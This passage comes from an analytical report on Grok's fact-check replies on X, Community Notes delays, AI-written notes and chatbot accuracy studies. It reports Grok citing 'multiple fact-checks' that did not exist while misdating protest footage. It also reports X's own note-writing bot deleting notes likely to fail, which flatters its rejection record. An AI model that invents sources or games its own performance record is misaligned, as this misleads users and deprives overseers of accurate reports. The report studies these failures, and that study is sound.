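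Professional fact-checkers also rarely confirm that a claim is true. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of verdicts were "true" in a collection of about 118,000 claims that 39 organisations had checked between 1995 and 2025. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, a local newsroom that answers readers' questions with a yes or no, at 73.7%. Letting readers choose the questions may therefore matter more than whether a person or a machine answers them. On X, Grok is the only one of these systems that routinely tells people a doubted post is right.

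A displayed note also doesn't always mean that a post's main claim is false. Wack and Warren used a language model to sort the 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true. More than half disputed the main claim, but 37.4% accepted it or didn't dispute it, and objected to something else, such as the framing or an outdated figure. One began with the concession that "the core story is true". A reader who sees only the note's label could easily miss this difference.

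### How late the notes arrive

Bobek and colleagues found that, in data from spring 2025, the median first request for a note came 7.5 hours after the post, the first proposed note after 10 hours, and the first note rated helpful after 21. In 85.7% of the cases where a helpful note eventually appeared, somebody had already called on Grok.

In Wack and Warren's sample, the median first draft of a note came half an hour after the first request to Grok, and the median displayed note came 7.3 hours after that request. On 45.5% of the posts with notes, a volunteer had written one before anyone in the sample asked Grok. Most of the delay seems to come after drafting, while a note collects ratings from people who disagree. The two medians cover different sets of posts, since most drafts are never displayed, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate of the wait.

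Notes may have become faster between 2025 and 2026. In Bobek's earlier data, the median helpful note came about 15 hours after the median verification request, twice the delay that Wack and Warren found. But the improvement could be smaller than it looks, because Bobek's team sampled a wider range of conversations and the 15-hour figure is the gap between two medians, which can differ from the median gap between a request and its note.

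Disasters seem to slow crowd notes down. *The trust consensus paradox*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours for helpful notes. For false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, the average was 46 hours, by which time correcting a false evacuation rumour does little good. Only 10% of the widely shared hurricane claims in the sample got a visible note.

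### What a displayed note changes

A 2025 study in PNAS, which Wack and Warren cite, used about 40,000 posts with proposed notes to measure the effect of displaying a note. The researchers compared each post that displayed a note with a weighted mix of posts that had been spreading similarly but displayed none. After the note appeared, reposts were about 46% lower than in the comparison mix, likes about 44% lower, and views only about 14% lower.

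Over a post's whole life the effect was much smaller, at less than 12% for reposts and 13% for likes, because a note can't undo sharing that has already happened. If a note cuts later reposts by 46% but total reposts by under 12%, only about a quarter of the reposts would have come after it. Bertani and colleagues estimate that half of a post's reposts on X happen within about six hours. A note displayed at six hours, with the same effect on later reposts, would have cut the total by about 23%.

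Grok's replies come much sooner but reach far fewer people. In Bobek's data, the median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts. Thirty such replies, the number Grok gave for each post with a displayed note, would total about 1,300 views. A post popular enough to attract a displayed note will often have many times that. A screenshot of a reply can spread further than the reply itself, though.

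It is harder to establish how far displayed notes agree with experts. Bertani and colleagues report early evidence that Community Notes can be about as accurate as professional fact-checking, but the two studies they cite are about crowdsourced fact-checking in general. In their own test, they had ten ordinary people judge each of 160 notes for helpfulness, half from before the switch to bridging and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the sample included notes that X never displayed. Displayed notes are probably right most of the time, but there is much less evidence about notes written in the first hours of an event, when even professional fact-checkers have little information.

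### Speed or outside validation

The requirement for agreement protects readers by giving people who are inclined to object to a note a chance to do so before it appears. No instruction to a chatbot can provide this protection. Grok's reply goes up about a minute after the request, and if it names an innocent man as a murder suspect, people can object only after the reply is public.

But raters can agree without having good evidence. Forty contributors who have all read the same hoax article about a hero named Edward Crabtree are no better informed than one, however much they differ on politics. Bridging is much less effective against errors that both camps share than against errors that appeal to only one. Shared errors are common soon after an attack, when everybody is reading the same few posts.

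People can also organise to vote a correct note down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted an unfounded claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs. Raters found the note helpful within about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. It is hard to prove that the appeal caused this, since ratings can shift for other reasons. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty other cases of this channel or another urging subscribers to rate notes a particular way.

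*Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists X's defences against this, including software that detects groups of accounts rating together, a model that predicts which notes will lose their status, and waiting periods to collect more ratings. The waiting periods make a note more stable but delay it when it would do the most good. Shortening them for a missile strike or a mass shooting would help both honest contributors and organised groups.

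For the first hour or two, readers usually have either a Grok reply or nothing. A reply is useful if it can point to something that doesn't depend on the latest news, such as a copy of the video from two years ago. It is much less useful on a question that only new reporting can settle, such as a suspect's name, and the reader loses little by waiting for that reporting. Once a note appears, Grok can use it, as it did with the faked video of Tel Aviv's airport. It is still worth opening the note's sources, especially if Grok agrees with the note, because Grok may just be repeating it.

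### Using requests to decide what people should check

Even when Grok answers wrongly, the exchange leaves a public record that somebody doubted the post. Indicator's Grok-is-this-True Tracker, introduced in *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026), builds on this idea by listing the posts that drew the most English-language fact-check requests. It gives each post's number of requests, a typical reply from Grok and any Community Notes that contributors have attached or proposed. Mantzarlis strongly advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving news, but considers a large number of requests a good sign that a post contains viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. The tracker has also helped reveal patterns of deception by prominent users, including one who subverted the rating of Community Notes.

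Community Notes contributors don't seem to use requests to Grok as a signal yet. Bobek and colleagues found that after accounting for a post's popularity and other features, how often people tagged Grok under it didn't reliably predict whether it would get a note. The type of request was a better predictor. Posts that people had asked Grok to verify had 3.7 times the odds of getting a helpful note compared with posts in the baseline category. Bobek and colleagues suggest that X could use requests to direct contributors' attention.

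X already lets users formally request a note on a post. In Bobek's sample, 11.2% of posts received at least one request. Users disproportionately request notes on posts from highly visible accounts. Tagging Grok is easier and more spontaneous, so it might bring in doubtful posts from less famous people. Tags asking Grok for verification also come slightly earlier, at a median of 6 hours, compared with 7.5 hours for the first formal note request.

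Ordinary comments may be faster still. In Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, the median misleading post drew a comment with a specific objection or evidence after six minutes, while the first note took 9.7 hours. Such a comment came before the note on 99.4% of the 1,841 posts studied.

That speed is probably exaggerated. A language model picked out the comments, and its labels matched human labels about 91% of the time. The posts had some 1,200 comments each, so if the model mistook only one ordinary comment in twenty for a fact-check, it would often do so within minutes of the post. Zhang and colleagues also counted comments that tried to correct a post, without testing whether the correction was right. When they counted only comments that linked to a fact-checking site, about half came before the first note. Comments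 may still contain evidence that a bare "is this true?" lacks, such as the older copy of a video or the name of the street.

A count of requests would be a poor way to rank posts. Suppose a senator's post has 400 requests from 10 million views, and a stranger's post about a poisoned reservoir has 40 from 100,000. The senator's post ranks first by count, but readers of the stranger's post were ten times as likely to question it. A newsroom would also have to consider how much harm each claim could do and how fast it is spreading. About half of the doubted posts may be true, so a high rank should prompt a check and never serve as a warning label by itself.

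People could also manipulate a ranking by tagging Grok from many accounts under a post they want to discredit. Counting each account once would help a little, as would excluding the roughly one request in four that seems to be rhetorical. Renault and colleagues found that fact-check requests to Grok come more often from Republicans and those to Perplexity more often from Democrats, so a list based on Grok alone would over-represent posts that Republicans doubt. Combining requests to both bots would make the list more balanced, and a post that users of both keep questioning would be a good candidate for the top.

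Contributors who work from such a list should see the doubted post before they see Grok's answer. Otherwise some will repeat its verdict in their notes, and Grok may later cite those notes as independent confirmation that it was right.

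## Notes drafted by AI and judged by people

X already uses requests to Grok to find posts for AI note writers to check. These are automated accounts allowed to propose Community Notes. When somebody writes "@grok is this true?" under a post, the post can enter a feed that X supplies to these accounts. Contributors then rate any proposed note, and X shows it under the post only if it passes the same bridging test as a volunteer's note.

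A reply bot posts its answer without anyone's approval. An AI-written note may come from the same model and contain the same mistake, but raters have a chance to stop the note.

### How an account qualifies

X announced the scheme in July 2025 and accepted the first AI writer on 2 September. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked in June 2026. The team runs Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so the paper is the operator's own account, though much of the code and data is public.

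Anyone can apply with an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and doesn't already belong to a contributor. The applicant's software writes practice notes, and X runs three automatic checks on the latest 50:

- At least 95% must have links that load.
- At least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse.
- A model trained on past ratings scores how well each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must beat the lowest-scoring fifth of displayed notes, and no more than 30% may score as badly as the bottom 5%.

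None of these checks tests whether a note is true. A neutral note with a working link could pass all three and still give the wrong date for a video. Accuracy depends on the developer's own precautions and on the raters.

Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 submitted a note for rating. An accepted account's daily quota depends on its score, which is the share of its notes that X displays minus the share that raters reject. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Among human notes with enough ratings, X displays 10.4% and raters reject 9.0%, so a bot with the average human record would score 1.4% and could submit about five notes a day.

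AI writers can annotate only posts in X's four feeds. The smallest averages 428 posts a day and includes only posts for which several users have formally requested a note. The largest averages 24,389 a day, and a post needs only one indirect sign of doubt, such as a question to Grok, to be included. A writer can use the largest feed only if at least 100 more of its notes were displayed than rejected in the past 90 days. This restriction matters during breaking news because posts reach the largest feed sooner. The median post is three hours old when it gets there, compared with about ten hours for the smallest feed, and a tenth of posts reach the largest feed within nine minutes.

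Purple text on the rating form and on the note's own page identifies the note as AI-generated. Miller and colleagues don't mention a label on the note where it appears under a post, so readers who don't open the note may not know that AI wrote it. AI writers cannot rate other people's notes, according to Analytics India Magazine.

### The "No Kings" footage

A note can spread an error even if it has not been approved. When Grok misdated MSNBC's protest footage in October 2025, it cited an unapproved note from an AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle. The footage showed a large crowd in Boston at one of the "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration on 18 October. The note read, in part, "This video is from a 2017 Boston protest, not today's No Kings rally", according to a screenshot reproduced by Lead Stories.

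The note was wrong. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, found that four Boston-area stations and one in New Hampshire had broadcast similar views on the day of the protest. That's Nonsense pointed out that reverse image searches found no copy of the footage from before October 2025, and that the amount of foliage on the trees differed from that in footage of the 2017 march, which took place in January. According to a BBC Verify report quoted by The Alaska Current (2025), the note cited three links about 2017 protests, but none supported its claim about the footage.

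Grok's replies gave the same wrong date and cited "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist. BBC Verify concluded that Grok had apparently taken the claim from the note. Other users shared screenshots of the note and the replies, and some readers must have thought they were two independent findings. Senator Ted Cruz's post accusing Democrats of dishonesty was gone by 21 October.

The rating system worked as X designed it to, since the note never appeared publicly under the post. But X showed the draft to contributors, with a banner reading "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". According to Indicator, there were already almost 1.3 million contributors, and any of them could take a screenshot. Grok could also retrieve the draft and repeat its claim to people who weren't contributors, bypassing the raters. X could prevent that by keeping notes out of Grok's search results until raters have approved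 them.

Both bots eventually corrected themselves. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the note writer posted a screenshot of its mistake and gave the right year. That's Nonsense reports that Grok was dating the footage correctly two days after its wrong answers, but also says the wrong answers lasted much of the week.

Raters have stopped other errors that got less attention. They voted down an AI note that placed a September 2025 incident "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". The error presumably arose because the model's training data stopped before Trump's second term.

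### A field test against human notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. A version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note should be written and drafted it if so. The software wrote no note for 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and none for another 6.9% because it had too little evidence.

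It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with the 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. They used a model to estimate that, on X's rating scale from 0 to 1, centrist raters gave human notes 0.785 and AI notes 0.104 more.

The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, it was nearly ten points on the left but only about one on the right. Raters were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources and less likely to call them argumentative. The AI notes cited Reuters nearly five times as often as the human notes. People more often cited posts on X. Grok's own pages were linked in 2.6% of the human notes, so a volunteer's note may also rely on a chatbot's answer.

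The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is a serious weakness during a war or a disaster. Li and Bakker's software had no reverse image search and couldn't check for SynthID watermarks. It did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources already exist.

X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes, even though the AI notes had better ratings. Timing explains much of this gap. People could write about a post as soon as they saw it, but the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On the 814 posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings, and the median was 51 ratings for human notes and 22 for AI notes.

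The penalty in X's scoring formula lowers a note's score most when the note has few ratings. Suppose the penalty works like five extra ratings of zero, and that the ratings alone would give a note a score of 0.50. The note would score 0.50 × 10 ÷ 15, or 0.33, after ten ratings and 0.50 × 40 ÷ 45, or 0.44, after forty. Only the second score passes X's threshold of 0.40, even though raters liked the note equally well in both cases.

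Li and Bakker tried several ways of correcting for this:

| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other on the same post | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Scores recalculated using only people who had rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The gap is statistically significant only in the first row. The last row is the fairest comparison of the notes themselves, because the same people judged both kinds. Its percentages are hypothetical and very low because the method discards most of the ratings. The AI notes also had a higher average score in that test, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

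With equal exposure, AI notes seem about as likely as human notes to qualify, and raters may like them slightly more. But this corrected comparison measures writing quality, and a note that would have qualified if it had come sooner does not help someone reading a false post that evening.

Raters' approval of a note doesn't prove that it is accurate. Among less favourable ratings, raters marked AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often. They called AI notes unnecessary more often (36.6% versus 25.7%), frequently because the software had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

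### Seven months of all notes

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers every AI note writer on X. R Street, an American think tank that opposes European-style regulation of content, analysed X's public data from September 2025 to 23 March 2026. It found 24 active AI accounts that had written 31,464 notes. They wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those X displayed. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes.

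R Street's result may look like the reverse of Li and Bakker's because R Street compared all notes, regardless of which posts they were on. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while volunteers can write about any post. On the posts in Li and Bakker's test, X displayed 18.0% of human notes too. Much of the gap R Street found may therefore come from which posts the bots write about.

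About 17.6% of the human notes in R Street's count classified a post as "not misleading", so they could not be displayed. Excluding them raises the display rate for human notes to about 11%. Every AI note in the data classified its post as misleading, so AI writers have not eased the shortage of notes confirming that real footage is real. R Street attributes the lack of "not misleading" AI notes to the interface, but X's developer documentation lists that classification as a permitted choice, so developers may be avoiding notes that X won't show.

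R Street makes a better case that AI notes save raters' time. AI notes needed about 304 ratings for each note displayed, compared with 908 for human notes. Differences between the posts that AI and humans wrote notes on must also account for some of this gap.

### When people revise an AI draft

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which let contributors improve an AI draft. A contributor with a good writing record flags a post, and Grok drafts a note using the post, its comments and any existing notes. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes. Grok then either writes a new version, which contributors rate again, or leaves the draft as it is. The note's status locks after two weeks without a change.

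In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined all 19,146 note versions written for 10,600 posts up to 5 May 2026. Feedback improved the notes, with final versions scoring significantly higher than first drafts. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable, and 4.8% objected to any use of AI.

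X displayed only 1.8% of these notes, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. If the 1.8% counts each version of a note separately, the share of posts that got a displayed note could be higher, but no more than about 3%.

The main problem seems to be a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five, even counting everyone who rated any version, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so a revised note has to collect most of its ratings again. Collaborative notes also take longer than others to get a decision. The feature is therefore poorly suited to the first hours of an event, when new facts would force repeated revisions. It may be more useful for posts with no other note, which made up 76.5% of those in the study.

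### Who writes the notes now

AI writers went from a small experiment to the main source of displayed notes in about eight months. The published counts cover different accounts and periods:

| Period | Source | Accounts included | Share of displayed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Columbia Journalism Review | Eight AI accounts | 5% to 10% a day |
| December 2025 | Indicator | All AI writers | 11% |
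| Early January 2026 | Indicator | All AI writers | About 18% |
| September 2025 to 23 March 2026 | R Street Institute | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Indicator | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% |
| 2 to 29 June 2026 | Miller and colleagues | X's own bot | 52% |

Indicator wrote in May that power over fact-checking on X was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Miller and colleagues' figures suggest that the power is even more concentrated. X's own bot, the Community Writer, runs from several accounts and produced more than half of displayed notes in June. If its share was nearly as large in May, some of the eight accounts Indicator identified probably belonged to X.

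The Community Writer uses the same public interface and quotas as other bots, and its code is open. It first predicts which posts are likely to earn a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then research and draft notes, and other models reject weak ones. For posts with pictures or video, one model compares screenshots of the post with the pages that the note cites. If a note claims that footage is old, a cited page must contain exactly the same footage, a rule that should have stopped the "No Kings" note.

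After submitting a note, the bot checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This helps explain how the bot produced 52% of displayed notes while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. The deletions also remove many bad notes before raters can formally reject them, which makes the bot's rejection rate look better.

X's bot is also fast, proposing its note first on 60% of the posts where another writer proposed one too. But Miller and colleagues acknowledge that human notes often do best on rapidly evolving topics. Li and Bakker likewise expect people to handle new situations better, while AI is good at summarising information that is already widely available.

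### Is the crowd being replaced?

The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If X's bot still wrote 52% of them in September 2026, then for every 100 notes displayed per day at the start, there were 186 at the end, and people wrote at most 89 of those. This rough estimate suggests that AI mostly added notes, while human output fell somewhat. R Street likewise found that volunteers kept proposing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month as AI output grew.

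Volunteers may have started to leave Community Notes before AI began writing notes. According to Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok began answering in threads in March 2025 to project how the program would have developed without it, in a working paper. Over the next three months, the numbers of note requests, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

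The timing fits the idea that people who can ask Grok have less reason to request or write a note. But the method, as Indicator describes it, can't separate Grok's effect from the effects of other changes that spring. The three-month baseline was also short and unusual, since it included Meta's announcement that it would copy Community Notes, which may have drawn in people who soon lost interest. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial fall in proposed notes but say their data don't show that Grok caused it. Bobek found that few posts with Grok requests had notes, which is another reason for doubt, though it doesn't rule out that Grok discouraged people from writing them.

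The claim is plausible but far from established. X could test it better with its own records. If tagging Grok substitutes for requesting a note, free users' requests for notes should have risen compared with those of paying subscribers after X stopped free users from tagging Grok in March 2026.

Community Notes could produce far fewer helpful notes if a small share of its volunteers left. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the top 1% of authors had written 36% of all helpful notes since the start of 2024.

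X originally presented AI writers as help for its contributors. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of product, now argues that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number on display. That number is fair evidence that raters approve of individual notes, because X can't display a note without their approval. But it also grows when bots submit more notes, and it doesn't show that contributors want bots to write most of them.

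Indicator objects that bots are replacing the people meant to make up the community, and that the choice of topics and languages now reflects how a few developers set up their software. Bias in that choice could get through the rating system undetected, because raters can only judge notes that have been written.

In June 2026, 42% of posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a person, a figure both sides can cite. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That probably happened on some posts, but the figure doesn't separate them from posts on which no person would have written a note anyway, or from any on which a volunteer had given up after repeatedly finding that a bot had already written one.

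Human raters are harder to replace with AI than human writers. R Street proposes using AI raters to help with the backlog, with their ratings clearly labelled in the data and given less weight than people's. They could sort drafts for human attention. But if their ratings counted towards displaying a note, several models might approve the same mistake because they had learned from similar data or found the same false page. The note could then appear before enough people had judged it.

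## How accurate the replies are

Grok's measured accuracy depends on whose verdicts researchers compare its replies with. Professional fact-checkers' archives contain few true posts and few new ones, because fact-checkers mostly publish verdicts on false claims and rarely do so in the first hours. Researchers can instead hire fact-checkers to judge a sample of posts, but the cost keeps the samples small.

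Displayed Community Notes are a free way to check Grok's accuracy. In Wack and Warren's data from early 2026, among posts that had a displayed note and a clear verdict from Grok, the verdict was "true" for about a fifth. That share overstates the error rate, because only 98 of the notes on those posts disputed the main claim. Counting just these lowers the figure to about 13%. Notes can't show when Grok wrongly calls a true post false, because X never displays a note that confirms a post.

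A second model can check hundreds of posts quickly, as Perplexity's search model did for Wack and Warren, but if both models find the same hoax, both may report it as true. Even identifying Grok's verdict takes some judgment. Two people sorted 100 of its answers into true, false, mixed and declined, and they agreed on 84. The language model that sorted the full sample agreed with each of them on 74. When both people read an answer as either true or false, they agreed 99% of the time, so nearly all the disagreement was about which answers were mixed.

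Judging replies by facts established later can reward a lucky guess. A bot that guessed after one hour that the Eastgate Bridge had not collapsed would score full marks if the bridge turned out to be standing. The information available about a claim can also change over time. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of Facebook, which removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, then allowed them again in May 2021 because the idea had begun to attract serious attention.

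### Grok and the professionals

Renault and colleagues compared the public bots with professional fact-checkers on posts that users had asked the bots about. In the February 2026 version of their study, Perplexity's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 57.7% of the time, slightly more often than Grok. The September version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, has a larger sample, which three hired professionals rated, according to Wack and Warren.

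| Version | Posts | Grok agreed with a fact-checker | Fact-checkers agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

The gap between Grok and the professionals shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4. More than half of that change happened because the professionals agreed with each other less often in the larger sample. Grok's rise of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance, since an agreement rate based on 188 posts has a margin of error of about seven points if each post counts as one comparison. Wack and Warren attribute the September figure to "Grok-3", which could mean the public bot or the same model tested separately. If it was tested separately, the two figures for Grok don't measure the same thing.

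### Why 58% agreement doesn't mean 42% wrong

Disagreement among fact-checkers limits how often a bot can match them. Suppose three fact-checkers rate 100 posts as true, false or mixed. They all agree on 45 posts, split two to one on 43, and give three different verdicts on the other 12. Any two of them then agree 59.3% of the time on average, the same rate as in the September study. A bot that gave the majority verdict, or any verdict when there was no majority, would match a randomly chosen fact-checker on 45 + 43 × ⅔ + 12 × ⅓ posts, or about 78. No bot could average higher, so a score of 58% is only about 20 points below the maximum.

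A rough model can estimate error rates from agreement rates. It assumes that each post has one right verdict out of three, that everyone makes mistakes independently, and that the two wrong verdicts are equally likely when someone makes a mistake. If a fact-checker is right with probability q, two fact-checkers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)² ÷ 2. For this to equal 59.3%, q must be about 75%. A bot that is right with probability b agrees with a fact-checker with probability b × q + (1 − b) × (1 − q) ÷ 2. For this to equal 57.9%, b must be about 73%. On these assumptions, Grok was wrong about 27% of the time and the professionals about 25%.

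Some of those errors would be mild, such as rating a mostly false post "mixed". But the model could also overstate Grok's accuracy. Professionals may disagree mainly about hard posts, while Grok may also get easy ones wrong, even if the agreement rate is the same. A better measure would be how often Grok contradicts a unanimous panel, particularly by answering "true" when all three professionals answer "false".

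### When two bots answer

Renault and colleagues also compared Grok's and Perplexity's verdicts on posts that both had rated. The bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts, while on 13.6% one answered true and the other false. On the remaining third, they differed less sharply. At least one bot must be wrong in each true/false split, so their average error rate across all the posts was at least 6.8%. It was probably much higher, because both can also be wrong about the same post.

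During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a rumour claimed that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Users on X asked Grok and Perplexity about it, and both confirmed it, according to NewsGuard. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard put it to 11 leading chatbots, and six repeated it as fact. When Grok and Perplexity give the same answer, they may therefore be relying on the same bad source. Conflicting answers are more useful, because they give the user a reason to check the evidence.

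### The same model outside the thread

In the February study, versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly through xAI's developer interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. Their agreement rate did not differ significantly from the rate among the fact-checkers themselves, though with only 100 posts, the study could have missed a modest difference.

The better result may reflect an easier task. The public bot has to handle a whole thread and write a short reply, and someone must then infer a verdict from that reply. A researcher using the interface can ask one clear question and request a rating. The versions may also have differed, since xAI introduced Grok 4 partway through the months the study covers.

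Timing may also matter, because the public bot answered when the user asked, while a later test can draw on articles published since then. Lu and Setiawan measured this advantage with Qwen3-14B, an open model, on claims from the AVeriTeC test set. The model got 78.2% of claims right using only evidence they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% when it could also use later and undated pages. They attribute about half of the gain to hindsight. Much of the rest came from having more evidence, since many claims had no evidence that clearly predated them. The gain was negligible on a second test set, but few of that set's pages were published after the claims.

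Researchers would have to send the interface exactly what the public bot received, in the same minute, to separate these causes. Until someone does that, a good score through the interface is weak evidence that the bot's replies in threads are accurate.

### Full Fact's before-and-after test

OpenAI and Google argued that the use of developer access in Full Fact's trial made their chatbots look worse than the ordinary products. The trial's great advantage is that the first round of questions came before each fact-check was online.

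Full Fact listed 33 model errors that it found before publication, 27 of which involved pictures or video. ChatGPT mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier, and Grok described a traffic jam in Armenia as people leaving Crimea because of fuel shortages. In one of the text errors, a Gemini model claimed that City of York Council had published statements about flag displays, when it had not.

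Grok made 23 of the 33 errors, alone or alongside other models, and ChatGPT made nine. At least one Gemini model was wrong in 21 cases, but Full Fact tested three of them, which made an error by at least one more likely. If Grok and ChatGPT both received every question, the difference between them is harder to attribute to how often each was tested. These counts aren't error rates. For example, the 27 visual errors don't prove that models are worse at pictures than at text, because Full Fact may have checked more pictures.

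Of the six errors after publication, five repeated a mistake and one was new. Google said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when the fact-checks were probably already online, so the retest can't show what Gemini users would have read on the day.

### High scores on same-day news

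Chatbots look far better in a much larger test. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC stories in six languages between 9 and 22 February 2026 and put them to six chatbots, typically within 24 hours of each story's publication. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%.

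These questions asked for details such as the city that hosted a round of peace talks, and each had an answer in a published article, which is often not the case for a doubted post. The multiple-choice format also helped. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average when the researchers removed the answer options in a separate one-day test. Grok may also have had better access to the source. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Grok linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%, and suggests that the gap partly reflects which companies respect the BBC's limits on automated access.

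Small mistakes in the question made the replies much less accurate. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in some of the questions about American and Canadian news, much as a user might misremember a name. Grok 4's accuracy dropped to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%. Grok pointed out the false detail less often than Gemini 3 Pro did (59% of the time compared with 80%) but gave more correct answers, because its searches often found the right facts anyway. Searching would help least in the first hour of a breaking story, when there may be no correct report to find.

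More than 70% of all errors in the main test came from retrieval, when the search found either nothing useful or a related story with different details. Every model did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models read Hindi well but often relied on English pages, so a single overall accuracy figure would overstate how accurate they are for someone asking in Hindi about a local emergency.

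### What an average hides

A bot's overall error rate can hide a much higher error rate on breaking news. Suppose a bot gets 5% of ordinary requests wrong but 30% of those about events less than six hours old. If one request in ten is about such an event, its overall error rate is 7.5%. A reader who saw only that figure would expect about one wrong answer in thirteen in the first hours after an attack, when the actual rate would be nearly one in three.

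These numbers are invented, because nobody has published the real ones. Renault and colleagues sampled requests made over eight months, and their headline figures don't separate out the first hours of events. Most of the claims in the PolitiFact test were old. Full Fact's trial suggests that errors are concentrated early on, as does the faked Tel Aviv airport video, about which 31% of Grok's early answers were wrong, but neither was a representative sample. Mantzarlis thinks Grok may be "more right than wrong at scale" and still be a particularly bad source during breaking news.

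*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of time. A language model wrote 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, and people then checked the claims. Each model tested judged the claims three times, using evidence available three days before the headline, on the day, and three days after. In one scoring mode, "ambiguous" was the right answer when the evidence was insufficient to judge a claim, which was the case for 3,698 claims at the earliest point and 1,489 at the last.

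At the earliest point, GPT-5.2 got 80.7% right in this mode, often by correctly answering "ambiguous". Llama-3.3-70B got 23.7%, because it kept giving definite verdicts. But a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 84.2%, more than any of the 18 models, so Xu and colleagues also report macro F1, which counts the rare settled claims as heavily as the unsettled ones. GPT-5.2's macro F1 was 0.64.

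*LiveFact* covers only text, and its first two time points are three days apart, so it can't separate the first hour of an event from the evening. It didn't test Grok either. The other results are also getting old:

| Test | Period | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | February to September 2025 | Public Grok and Perplexity bots, plus Grok through the interface |
| Xu and colleagues | Events from November 2025 | 18 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 |
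| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| Full Fact's trial | Five months from February 2026 | Grok 4, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro |

None of these tests covers the models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a newer project that asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. The questions covered simple facts and British civic matters such as voter ID, so the results don't measure accuracy on breaking news.

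### A test for breaking news

A proper test would start collecting posts as soon as an event began. Researchers would set the selection rule before the event, such as sampling from all posts about it that drew at least five fact-check requests in the first day. The sample would then include true posts, posts with pictures and posts in several languages, and researchers could not pick out the posts that Grok had got wrong.

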